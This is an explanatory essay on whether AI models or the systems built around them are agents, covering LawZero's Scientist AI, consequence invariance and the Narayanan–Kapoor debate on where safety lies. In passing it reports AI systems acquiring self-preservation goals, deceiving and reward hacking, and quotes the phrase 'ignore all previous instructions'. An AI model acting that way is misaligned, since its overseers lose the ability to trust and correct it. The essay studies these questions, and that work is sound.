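# Non-agency in model weights and in deployed AI systems

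## Weights, scaffolds and what it means to call an AI an agent

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts in them to achieve goals. AI companies now sell agents that write and run software, search the web and buy things online with little supervision. Some researchers propose non-agentic AI as an alternative, which would predict, explain or answer questions without pursuing any goal. They hope to keep much of the usefulness of powerful AI while avoiding machines whose goals conflict with their builders' goals.

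The claim that a particular AI isn't an agent is ambiguous, and we need some vocabulary to distinguish its possible meanings. A company may train one model and sell it in a chat window, inside a programming tool and as a component for other firms' products. The claim might be true of one of these products and false of another, or it might be true of the model itself, however it is used.

### One question through a chat product

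Suppose a passenger asks the chat assistant on a railway company's website whether the 7:40 to Lyon will run tomorrow. The railway rents the model behind the assistant from an AI developer rather than training one itself, like the firm in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's AI.

The box where the passenger types is the interface. It passes the text to the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model. Before sending the question to the model, the scaffold puts more text in front of it: instructions from the railway, the earlier part of the conversation, and a list of tools with the format for requesting each one.

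All of this goes to the model as a single input. The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of one connection in a network of simple units. Training adjusted the weights and then stopped, and nothing the passenger types will change them. For any input text, the weights determine the probability of each possible next word fragment. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the output is complete.

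Here the first output is a line of text, in the agreed format, that requests a timetable lookup. On its own the line does nothing. The scaffold recognises the format, queries the railway's database, adds the result to the text and calls the model a second time. The second output is the answer that the train will run, but twelve minutes late. The scaffold passes this answer through a filter and the interface displays it.

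Next month the railway lets the assistant issue refunds too. The weights stay the same, but a line of text that requests a refund now triggers a payment. The railway is the operator, the party that decides how to deploy the model and for what purpose. The deployed system includes the weights, scaffold, interface, permissions and the people running it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

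Engineers make much the same distinction. *SIA* (2026), a paper on AI that improves itself, defines the scaffold (or "harness") as the fixed part of an agent other than its weights, including the standing instructions, the code that routes tool requests and the code that extracts a final answer. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), writes θ for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, which includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and treats an agent's behaviour as the joint product of the two. Changing either one alone may change the behaviour.

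In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of "AI model" and "AI system", and found the boundary between the two ambiguous in many of them. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface. Similarly, a passage of the European Union's AI Act reproduced in *AI Act Documents* describes models as essential components of AI systems that become systems only when someone adds further parts. The Act does not define "agent", but according to the European Commission, an AI agent will typically contain a model and count as a system.

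### Scientist AI

The best-known proposal for non-agentic AI is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to build it, and in September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany awarded LawZero C$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Developers train today's models to imitate human writing and then reward them for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio argues that both stages instil goals that nobody specified, probably including self-preservation, because staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. A Scientist AI would explain its data instead of imitating the people who wrote it. Its trained core, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is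 true, and its training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) foresee three uses: helping human scientists, checking other AIs' proposed actions and blocking the dangerous ones (a Predictor in this role is called a Guardrail), and helping researchers build even more capable AIs safely.

### What makes something an agent

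Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give LawZero's fullest plain-language account of agency in *The Scientist AI*. They start from decision theory, where a rational agent is anything that acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose its actions to further its interests. From this they derive three "pillars", each of which comes in degrees.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a number, while a chess robot can move pieces around a board. Connecting a language model to the internet lets it write to strangers, search databases and run programs. Bengio and his co-authors put a person with locked-in syndrome at the bottom of the range, because such a person may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world at all.

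Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that brings the preferred ones about. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing. Formally, a goal-directed agent "breaks an a priori symmetry" between outcomes, all else being equal. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, is the example that makes this precise.

Suppose a classifier sorts medical scans into those with a tumour and those without. Under the usual training score, log likelihood, its loss on each scan is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the correct class. If a share *p* of some type of scan shows a tumour, the classifier minimises its average loss by reporting a tumour probability of exactly *p*. The score rewards only matching the frequencies in the data, so by this account the classifier has no preference. If the designer instead counts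 every tumour scan twice, the best report becomes 2*p*/(1+*p*), and a true chance of 20 per cent is reported as 33 per cent. Fornasiere and colleagues say that this classifier does have a preference.

That may seem a generous use of the word, since the classifier only biases its reports and does nothing to make tumours more or less common. But the example does distinguish describing what is there from favouring one answer for a reason other than the evidence, and the two are easy to confuse.

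Intelligence, the last of the pillars, covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows. An entity is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all of the pillars, and Fornasiere and colleagues expect that removing any one would cut the risk substantially. A brilliant, goal-driven system still cannot affect the world without affordances, and a system with no goals has no reason to use even vast affordances in one direction rather than another. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, narrows the affordances and aims to do without goal-directedness. The 2025 paper explains that the design restricts two pillars, though one might be enough, because agency comes in degrees and a safety design should have some redundancy.

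### Where the pillars sit

A model's affordances come from its deployment. The railway's model could not refund anyone until the railway connected it to the payment system. Sun and colleagues make the same point with a program that plays a video game. The trained model produces a probability for each possible move, and the surrounding system makes the move. They conclude that the capacity to act "resides in the system, not in the model."

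A system that cannot act on its own output can still affect the world through the people who read it. A program that calculates credit scores cannot grant a loan, but bank staff read the score and then approve or refuse one. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues hold that even an AI confined to an isolated computer keeps some affordances, because its operators read its output and may act on it. How large an affordance displaying text is depends on who reads it.

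An AI system's intelligence is largely in its weights. A scaffold can help by supplying a notebook, a search engine or more time to work on a problem, but the ability to use them comes mostly from training.

Goal-directedness is the disputed property. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a language model trained only to model human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that it can easily become so through scaffolding, instruction tuning (further training on examples of instructions and good responses) or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights, but scaffolding does not. Scaffolding works because the model has learned to predict text written by people, who are agents. When a prompt includes a goal, the model continues it with roughly what a person with that goal would have written.

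So the same sort of behaviour can come from the weights or from code outside the model, and the tumour classifier shows that the match can be exact. If the training score is left unweighted, the classifier reports 20 per cent. One line of code outside the model can then turn every report *p* into 2*p*/(1+*p*), so that the hospital sees 33 per cent, just as it did when the preference was in the weights. Nobody reading the screen could tell the two arrangements apart, but an engineer who took the model to another hospital could, because the preference would move with the model only if it was in the weights.

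Researchers disagree about how much of a large model's behaviour carries over from the trained network to the systems built on it. Bengio thinks a great deal does. He writes that after reinforcement learning ends, the system "keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming", which would make goal-seeking a trait of the trained network in any product that uses it. Others doubt that a model's behaviour carries over so reliably between settings. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) examines the common assumption that a bare model's answers reveal how an agent built on it will behave. It identifies four places where the assumption could fail (inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing), but describes its evidence as preliminary and treats the matter as an open empirical question.

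### Three claims that "non-agentic" can make

Given all this, a person who calls an AI non-agentic could be making any of three claims.

Non-agency in the weights means that the trained model has no goals that its outputs serve. If this is true of a model, it remains true of that model in every product that uses it, until somebody retrains the model.

The claim that a deployed system is not an agent applies to a particular arrangement of model, scaffold and operator. It can be true of a railway's timetable assistant in March and no longer true in April if that arrangement changes.

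The claim about conversion is that someone with access to a non-agentic model could not readily turn it into an agent. How readily they could do so may differ between a member of the public who can only submit questions and a laboratory that has a copy of the weights.

These claims are easy to confuse, partly because they all use the same adjective. Fornasiere and colleagues apply "non-agentic" to the untrained network they start from, the idealised predictor that training aims for, and a form of deployment in which users may ask only factual questions and not what an agent would do. The first two uses concern the weights, and the third concerns a system.

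The claims about the weights and about the system can come apart in both directions, as the following examples show.

| | The system does not act as an agent | The system acts as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-agentic weights** | A Predictor behind a question box: a researcher enters a statement and reads off its probability | The same Predictor inside a program that asks which action would most probably reach a goal, carries that action out, and repeats with the result |
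| **Agentic weights** | A chess network, trained by reward to win, that annotates finished games for a magazine | The same network directing a robot arm in a live match |

The table reduces matters of degree to yes or no, and not everyone would accept its rows. Someone who thinks that only systems can be agents will say that the annotating network is a catalogue of good moves with no goal in it. This disagreement matters little for chess, but much more if the network gives advice on subjects where its answers can change what happens next, because a leaning in the weights could then affect events by influencing what the reader does.

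Conversion moves a model within the table. Adding a scaffold moves it from the left column to the right, and retraining can move it from the upper row to the lower. Sometimes the move requires no new software. If a friend reads the network's annotations aloud to a tournament player through a hidden earpiece during the game, the network is winning live matches, and the player's hand has supplied the affordance.

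Bengio and his co-authors accept that their own design could move in this way. In 2025 they described a user who repeatedly asks a Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal and has other software carry out the answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that the Predictor will not develop dangerous goals of its own, but states that these guarantees "do not preclude" its use as part of an agentic system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agentic extensions of the Predictor among the organisation's own current lines of research.

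## The view that safety, and with it agency, belongs to the system in use

If the same Predictor can be used behind a question box or inside an agent, the weights may be the wrong place to look for agency. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar conclusion about safety in March 2024. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology (then called AI Snake Oil), they wrote that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer questions about AI safety at the level of the model alone. Extending their claim from safety to agency requires a premise that they did not supply.

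### The phishing argument

A phishing email tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might warn an employee about an urgent deadline and ask her to click a link. The malicious content is on the web page behind the link, not in the email's text, and the attacker never shows that page to the model.

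The argument they build on this example goes roughly as follows:

1. Whether a request is harmful often depends on its context, such as what the person asking will do with the output.
2. Someone who wants to misuse a model can leave that context out of the input.
3. A model cannot treat two requests differently if it receives the same input for both.
4. So a model cannot refuse the harmful requests while granting the harmless ones.
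5. So the main defences against misuse must be outside the model.

The premise about identical inputs is implicit in the essay, but it follows from the way weights work. If a marketing firm and a thief submit the same text, a model that refuses the thief nine times in ten will also refuse the firm nine times in ten. Suppose that 1,000 people send this text and ten are thieves. Refusing everyone stops ten crimes and turns away 990 honest customers. Refusing half of them at random stops about five crimes and turns away about 495 honest customers. More training can change how often the model refuses this text, but it cannot make the model refuse thieves at a higher rate than honest customers who send it.

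This problem differs from jailbreaking, where a user finds wording that gets past a model's training to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might eventually fix jailbreaks. The phisher doesn't need a jailbreak, because writing a polite email about a deadline breaks no rule.

They apply the same reasoning to biology and to propaganda. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. On propaganda, they cite social media research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did. A propagandist could therefore ask a perfectly truthful model, including an honest Predictor, to summarise real news stories and then add the misleading context herself.

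The premise that attackers can withhold context is the easiest to dispute, since the people who deploy a model partly control what it receives. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that providers verify their users and reserve riskier outputs for verified ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that a company hosting a model can review hundreds of queries from one account and find abuse that no single query would reveal. But identity checks and account reviews are parts of the deployed system, so if they work, they weaken the premise while leaving the conclusion about where to put the defences largely intact.

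### How far the argument reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay is mainly about misuse, in which they include students cheating on homework as well as crime. They think the argument also applies, "though less strongly", to many other failures, including accidents, biased or toxic output, and reward hacking, where a system scores well by means its designers did not intend. They don't analyse these failures in full. They accept that studying the models makes sense when the problem is people relying too much on faulty legal or medical advice.

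They also allow exceptions for some kinds of misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to generate them without any context. They say the same of reproducing memorised copyrighted text. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. They added that many developers reasonably refuse to generate any nudes, which blocks far less legitimate use than refusing all emails would. So even on their account, a defence inside the model can work if the output is harmful in every context or if refusing everyone blocks little legitimate use.

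The title claims more than the argument supports. The phishing example shows that a model cannot *ensure* safety against people who hide their purposes, but not that a model cannot be dangerous in itself. Several readers made this objection in the comments at AI as Normal Technology. One asked about a model that does something malicious without any request from its user. Another complained that the essay treats two claims as one: that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety, and that they cannot threaten it. The readers seem to be right, because missing context doesn't explain why a model would act against a user who has hidden nothing.

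### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

The two returned to the subject in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Here the phisher uses a program that scans social media, picks targets, writes the messages and exploits the accounts it breaks into. They argue that no single task is inherently malicious and that the harm comes from how the attacker combines the tasks, which is visible only in the attacker's own code. They now call the limitation inherent and unlikely to be fixable, but they credit model alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs and making casual attacks somewhat harder.

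Narayanan and Kapoor object to the proposal that developers give models more context. They argue that a model would need extensive access to users' personal information to judge their intentions. This would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access its task requires, and would create a new store of data that thieves could target.

The 2025 essay covers misalignment as well as misuse. In misalignment, an AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user although nobody meant any harm. The essay again places the main defence downstream of the model. Secure infrastructure protects against an attack whether a person or an AI started it. Organisations also try out a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them "as quickly as possible", people would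 stop using it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

This argument rests on a claim about how organisations adopt technology, not on withheld context. The claim is most open to doubt when a system behaves well during testing and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem and note that defenders have the advantage of access to a system's internals, which in practice would include its weights. They also say that some designs are more prone to misalignment than others, especially reinforcement learning that pursues a single objective over a long period, and that research on alternatives is important. Bengio could agree with both points, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect such systems to be ineffective more than dangerous.

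*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their later essay for the same institute, argues that restricting access to models relies on a single chokepoint, which is unreliable when openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. It favors resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In biology, this would include better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would help against an attack whether or not AI was involved.

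The most recent statement of their position is milder in tone than the first. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a broad portfolio of defences "of which alignment is only one part", and want resilience to become central to it. This is consistent with the text of the 2024 essay, which already denied that work on models was useless, though the essay's title suggested a much stronger view.

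### From safety to agency

None of these arguments is about whether weights can be agentic. Replacing "is harmful" with "serves a goal" in the phishing argument would not show that they can't be. It would show only that the model cannot determine what it is being used for, because whether an output serves somebody's goal depends on context the model may well lack. A model could lack that context and still have goals of its own, as a translator does when she works on one page of a contract without knowing what the deal is about.

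The safety argument depends on what the attacker hides, since a well-trained model could refuse to write the email if the phisher's whole plan were in the input. Agency doesn't depend on missing information in this way. If a program uses a model's predictions to pursue some goal, its full source code could be added to the model's input, and as long as the predictions stayed the same, the program would pursue its goal exactly as before.

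The argument about agency instead needs the premise that a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) come close to this premise when they locate the harm in how an attacker combines harmless tasks. But they use the point to explain why the model lacks the information it would need, and they don't ask what has goals.

Engineers have relied on a similar premise about safety for decades. In *Building Safe Software* (1986), the engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that computers are not inherently unsafe. Software cannot burn or explode, and it usually does physical harm only by sending signals to equipment that can. Her later book *Engineering a Safer World* updates System Safety, an approach that aerospace engineers developed in the 1950s. The book's central idea, which the blog Understanding Society quotes in *System safety engineering* (2014), is that "Safety is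 a system property, not a component property".

*Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), on the same blog, reproduces one of Leveson's examples, the rule that a machine's power must never be on while its access door is open. The door and the power supply can each work perfectly, and the machine can still kill somebody. The rule concerns the relation between the two parts, so an engineer who tested each on its own would find nothing wrong. Leveson calls such properties emergent. The risk-management company DNV likewise argues in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1* that safety is not a property of components and that studying them outside the system will not reveal it. When engineers applied Leveson's method to the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, they found that components which worked well individually had problems together.

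It's less clear how much of this engineering tradition carries over to advanced AI. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by deciding what counts as the system and specifying the conditions in which it will run, and that they usually consider intended use rather than attacks. He argues that each step raises unsolved scientific questions when the system is a highly capable AI. The phishing argument is about attacks, which this tradition usually doesn't consider. Leveson's example makes the composition premise plausible for safety, but we need a different kind of example for goals, because a door has no goals and the question about a large model is whether it has any.

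### A dam, a predictor and one line of code

Suppose a storm is coming and a program controls the two gates of a dam. The program has three possible actions. For each, it queries a predictor for the probability that the water will stay below the top of the dam until Sunday if the program takes that action. Assume the predictor's estimates are honest and the predictor has no goals.

| Action | Chance that the water stays below the top | Chance that it overflows |
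|---|---|---|
| Keep both gates closed | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Open one gate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open both gates | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The next line of code picks the action with the largest number in the middle column, so the program opens both gates. In symbols, the code chooses the action *a* that maximises P(*G* | *a*), where *G* is the goal of keeping the water below the top.

A saboteur then edits that line so that it picks the smallest number. This amounts to replacing *G* with its opposite, whose probabilities are in the right-hand column. The program keeps both gates closed, which gives the dam an 80 per cent chance of overflowing. The predictor received the same three questions and gave the same answers. Its weights are unchanged, but the system that protected the town now works to flood it.

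In terms of decision theory, the predictor supplies the beliefs, the line of code supplies the preference and the gates supply the affordances. A programmer could extend this by listing many possible outcomes *o*, giving each a value *u*(*o*), and having the code choose the action with the highest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*). The system would then meet the textbook definition of a rational agent, and its preferences would be a list of numbers in an ordinary file. If the program also repeated the calculation every hour with fresh readings, it would adjust the gates as the storm developed.

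One could object that one part of the system, the line of code, does have the goal. This is partly right, since that line determines whether the system seeks a flood or prevents one. But the line only compares three numbers, and it would compare them the same way whatever they represented. It relates to water only through the questions the program sends to the predictor and the gates the program operates. Either way, the goal is not in the weights, which is what matters for Scientist AI.

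The example proves that a system can be an agent even if its weights have no goals. It cannot prove that weights never have goals, because the lack of goals in these weights was an assumption. A committee may pursue a policy that no member wanted, even though its members have goals.

Reversing the code's goal also doesn't show that a real model's weights are non-agentic. The chess network described earlier was trained by reward to win, and a programmer could have the system play whichever move the network rates lowest, so that it loses game after game. The reversal works as well here as it did at the dam, even though this network is a standard example of agentic weights.

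Now drop the assumption that the predictor at the dam is honest. Suppose that training left it with a leaning towards floods, and that it reports 0.7 for closed gates and 0.2 for open ones. The town's code, which is unchanged and well meant, picks the largest number and keeps the gates closed. Anyone who checked the code would find nothing wrong with it. (Under the saboteur's code the same false numbers would save the town, so a predictor with such a leaning could serve it reliably only if it could work out how the program used its answers. Missing information matters here after all, this time as a protection.)

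The view that agency belongs to the system has a modest version and an ambitious one. The dam example is enough to establish the modest version, that a system can be an agent without agentic weights. The ambitious version holds that weights are never agentic, which needs a separate argument. Only experiments can show how much real scaffolds change the behaviour of real models.

### O'Keefe's reply

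Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with a post titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought they had made several important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model, and sometimes by changing the system or the setting in which people use it. Choosing where to make changes takes skill, he said, and blanket statements that rule out one or the other don't help.

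Later work on controlling what models can do supports him. *Position* (2026) sorts the available methods into controls on the training data, changes to the weights or to the model's internal representations, and guardrails around the deployed system. It recommends combining them because each has characteristic failures when used alone. Guardrails, for instance, do little once a model's weights are public, because users who run their own copy can switch the guardrails off. Controls on training data can fail because a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful.

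O'Keefe's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is smaller than the titles suggest. They accept that alignment has some value and name cases where it's the right defence, while he accepts that many defences belong outside the model. They differ mostly over what it means to call safety a "property" of a model. For O'Keefe, it is enough that changing the model sometimes makes people safer. Narayanan and Kapoor take the word to mean that one could judge the model safe without knowing how anyone will use it. Both can be right about the same model, just as better brakes make a bus safer even though inspecting them isn't enough to show that a journey will be safe.

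His practical point largely applies to agency too. If the predictor at the dam is biased towards floods, the obvious remedy is to retrain or replace it, because improving the line of code that picks the largest number would not help. The same remedy applies to the model that turns on its user unprompted. A developer who can train a model without goals removes one source of danger, even if other people can still build agents around it.

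But the fact that changing the weights helps doesn't show that the goal was in them. In the example of the honest predictor and the saboteur's code, the developer could defeat the saboteur by changing the weights to remove the predictor's knowledge about dams. The predictor would then return 0.5 for every action, which would leave the code no basis for selecting one. The weights never contained the saboteur's goal, so the change would remove only knowledge, and the town would lose its flood forecast.

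O'Keefe's reply therefore gives good reason to care about the claim that the weights are non-agentic, but it gives little support to the claim about conversion. The saboteur needs only accurate answers about what will happen if the gates open or stay closed, and a Predictor's whole purpose is to give accurate answers. Even if training removed every goal from its weights, those answers would be as useful to him as to the town.

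## The view that training can make the weights non-agentic

The example of the honest predictor at the dam simply assumed that the predictor had no goals. Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero think that the right training can make this true of a real and very capable model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* contains their fullest argument. It describes a training process without imitation of human writing or reward for pleasing human raters, the two features that they blame for the unwanted goals of today's models. Rewarding a model for pleasing raters rewards it for an effect on the world, namely a change in somebody's opinion. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that the new approach requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data.

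### Labelling who said what

Developers usually train a language model on text more or less as they find it. LawZero would first sort every piece of text into one of two kinds, a step it calls contextualization. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that somebody has run, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, a record that a source said something at a particular time and place. The Flat Earth Society, for instance, claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The claim is false, but it is true that the Society made it in 2025, so the Predictor can learn from a record of the claim without treating the claim as a fact.

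The claim becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth the data never show directly. Another trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain each record. Whenever somebody has claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals. The Predictor must then give that statement a probability, which trains it to estimate the truth of plain statements even in fields where verified facts are scarce. A user who later asks about X in the factual form should get an estimate of whether X is true, not a guess at what people would say about it.

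Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the dam's gates are sound, and the owner then announces that they are. If the owner's press office would have announced this whatever the state of the gates, a model that has learned the office's habits will give the announcement a probability of nearly 100 per cent. The chance that the gates are sound is still 90 per cent, because the announcement is no evidence either way. Suppose an inspector also calls the gates sound, which she does 95 per cent of the time when they are and 30 per cent of the time when they aren't. The chance that they are sound then rises to 0.855/(0.855 + 0.030), or about 97 per cent. The Predictor should estimate the probability that the gates are sound, not the probability that the press office would say so.

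This labelling also changes what the model learns from text that expresses goals. The Predictor treats such text as evidence about the people who wrote it rather than as an example to imitate. A novel in which a robot schemes to avoid shutdown is evidence about novelists, and a web page with the words "ignore all previous instructions" is evidence that somebody wrote them.

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but do not yet offer a finished algorithm for it. They also assume that the factual form will keep its intended meaning in fields where the training data contain almost nothing but claims. They support this assumption by arguing that a statement about the world can explain what many different people say, in many languages, and so compresses the data well, but they say the assumption still needs testing.

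### The Bayesian posterior as the target

The 97 per cent in the example is a posterior probability, which Bayes' rule yields when one updates a prior estimate on new evidence. Bengio and colleagues make the posterior the target of training for every query at once. They write P_0 for a prior over possible causal models of the world and D_n for a fixed dataset of *n* records. The target probability that *y* is true, given *x*, is then

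P_n(*y* | *x*) = P_0(*y* | *x*, D_n).

A training score J measures how far a Predictor, Q, is from this target. J is never negative, and it is zero only if Q agrees with P_n on every query. J must not contain any weighting that moves the best answer away from the posterior, as the double weight on tumour scans does.

Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because the prior and the data determine it completely, leaving no room for a reporting strategy. Honest answers can still be wrong. More computing power brings Q closer to P_n, but moving P_n closer to the truth takes better data or a better prior. The prior also has to be neutral, and they suggest one that favours causal models with short descriptions. They do not analyse the possibility that someone rigs the prior or the dataset so that the target leads to harm.

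### Accuracy without influence

A system that aims at accuracy may still steer events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A Predictor whose answers influence events might also be able to make its predictions come true, and training that rewarded it for being right about those events would reward it for doing so.

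The remedy is consequence invariance. Stated informally, it requires that the training score, the updates to the weights and the choice of which saved version of the model to keep not favour or disfavour a Predictor for how its answers affect the world after they are released. This applies whether the developers have observed those effects, have forecast them or merely hope for them. So developers may not release several versions and keep the one that makes the fewest errors in use, because it might have made fewer errors by making the world easier to predict.

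The developers may still train the Predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. The training score depends on how closely the forecast matches the posterior, not on whether the forecast event would be good or bad. If the developers later observe what an answer led to, they can add the observation to the dataset for a new training run, where it is treated like any other record.

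Bengio and colleagues exclude any loop in which the results of deployment influence which future Predictors are selected. A company that sold two Predictors and kept developing the one its customers preferred would seem to create such a loop, even if customer preferences appeared nowhere in its training code.

When LawZero first released the paper's introduction, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Predictor "has no stake" in which outcomes its predictions bring about. In the version dated 14 July 2026, they changed this to "is given no stake". The new wording describes the training rather than the trained weights. Somebody could accept it and still doubt the original claim, since a network might acquire a stake that nobody gave it. The rest of the argument has to rule out that possibility.

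### Invariance as a symmetry

For the Predictor's answers, as opposed to its training code, Bengio and colleagues define a lack of preference as a symmetry. Suppose somebody will toss a fair coin tomorrow, and imagine swapping heads and tails in every possible future. The swap changes neither the past nor any of the prior probabilities. A Predictor that is neutral between heads and tails should give the same answer to a question about the original futures and to the matching question about the swapped ones.

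In general, let σ be any relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probabilities. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(*y* | *x*) = Q(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every such σ and every query. A training score is invariant if it gives a Predictor and its relabelled version the same score. A training process is invariant if a step from one Predictor to another is exactly as probable as the step between their relabelled versions. The posterior P_n passes this test, and so does a Predictor that answers 50 per cent to everything. Bengio and colleagues require invariance of the score and the training process but not of every Predictor along the way, because a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors.

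A random walk illustrates the definition. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right at each tick. Its chance of moving right equals the probability the Predictor has just announced, but is kept between 1/4 and 3/4. If the Predictor announces 0.7, the marker moves right 70 per cent of the time and the forecast is accurate, but 0.3 would have been just as accurate. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker anywhere on the line while remaining perfectly accurate, which makes this a good test of whether invariance adds anything to accuracy.

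The relevant relabelling swaps left and right. Let *b*(*z*) be the Predictor's push at position *z*, defined as the announced chance of a move to the right minus one half. Invariance requires that *b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*), and so *b*(0) = 0. No invariant Predictor can follow a policy of pushing the marker towards +5 from wherever it starts, because it would have to push right at −3 and therefore, by the equation, push left at +3, away from the target.

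Bengio and colleagues point out a gap in the example. A policy that pushes right from every negative position and left from every positive one satisfies the equation, yet it drives the marker towards zero. The symmetry doesn't rule this out, because zero is its own mirror image. The equation also allows an invariant Predictor to push the marker to +5 whenever it is on the right and to −5 whenever it is on the left. Such a Predictor would have no preference between the two sides, but it would reliably control the marker's distance from the centre.

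A second version of the example removes the gap by putting the marker on a ring and choosing its starting point at random after deployment. Every position then has equally likely twins, and an invariant Predictor can't favour any of them. In general, the protection depends on how many such twins of an outcome the query language can express, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. The outcomes that worry people most may have few. A future in which humans can still switch off their AI systems differs in much more than labels from one in which they can't, and it is hard to think of a relabelling that would swap the two and leave all the prior probabilities unchanged.

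### Three Predictors and a rule for withholding answers

Bengio and colleagues use separate symbols for three things that the word "Predictor" could refer to. The trained Predictor, Q, is the fixed function from queries to probabilities that training produces, and it is the only one of the three that consists of weights alone. The deployed Predictor, Q̃, is what the scaffold releases in response to each query, which may differ from Q's answer or be no answer at all. The guardrailed Predictor, γ_Q, is one policy for deploying Q, under which Q also estimates the harm its own answers would do.

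The policy works as follows. The system's designers first specify a harmful event, H. When a query arrives, Q produces an answer, *q*. The scaffold then asks Q how probable H is if it releases *q*, and how probable H is if it releases nothing. It compares the two in log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release *q*) − logit Q(H | release nothing) ≥ α,

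where α is a threshold that the designers choose.

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor answers 55 per cent and estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would lead to the harmful event. If the chance would be 1 per cent when the system gave no answer, the difference in log-odds is −0.85 − (−4.60), or about 3.7, so releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The system would therefore withhold the prediction under any sensible threshold.

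The rule treats silence as the safe choice, but Bengio and colleagues note that withholding an answer can itself be risky, and that such cases need a separate analysis. Withholding a flood forecast from a town would be one such case.

### What "dangerous" means

Because Q estimates the harm of its own answers, a Predictor that underestimates harm will let its own harmful answers through. The definition of a dangerous Predictor therefore uses the honest posterior, P_n, instead. Q is dangerous if deploying γ_Q for all queries raises the log-odds of H under P_n by more than a limit called A_safe, compared with never answering anything. The designers set this limit for the whole deployment, whereas α applies to one answer at a time.

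Whether a set of weights counts as dangerous depends not just on the weights but also on the harm H that the designers named, the withholding threshold α, and what users will do with the answers. If the designers lowered α, the same weights might stop being dangerous. If nothing the system released could affect H, no weights would be dangerous, whatever goals they had. A Predictor that slants its answers to flatter its users has a bias that training was supposed to prevent, but it isn't dangerous with respect to toxins unless the flattery helps somebody make one.

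The theorem that follows is about which weights training is likely to produce, but it sorts the weights by what a deployed system would do with them. It bounds the chance that the Predictor does a specified kind of harm behind a Guardrail. This may well be more useful than a proof that the Predictor is not an agent, but the theorem doesn't prove that or bound the probability that the weights contain a goal.

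### The theorem

Training involves chance, in the random starting weights and in the order of the data, so it could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training score J. They then prove that at every step of training

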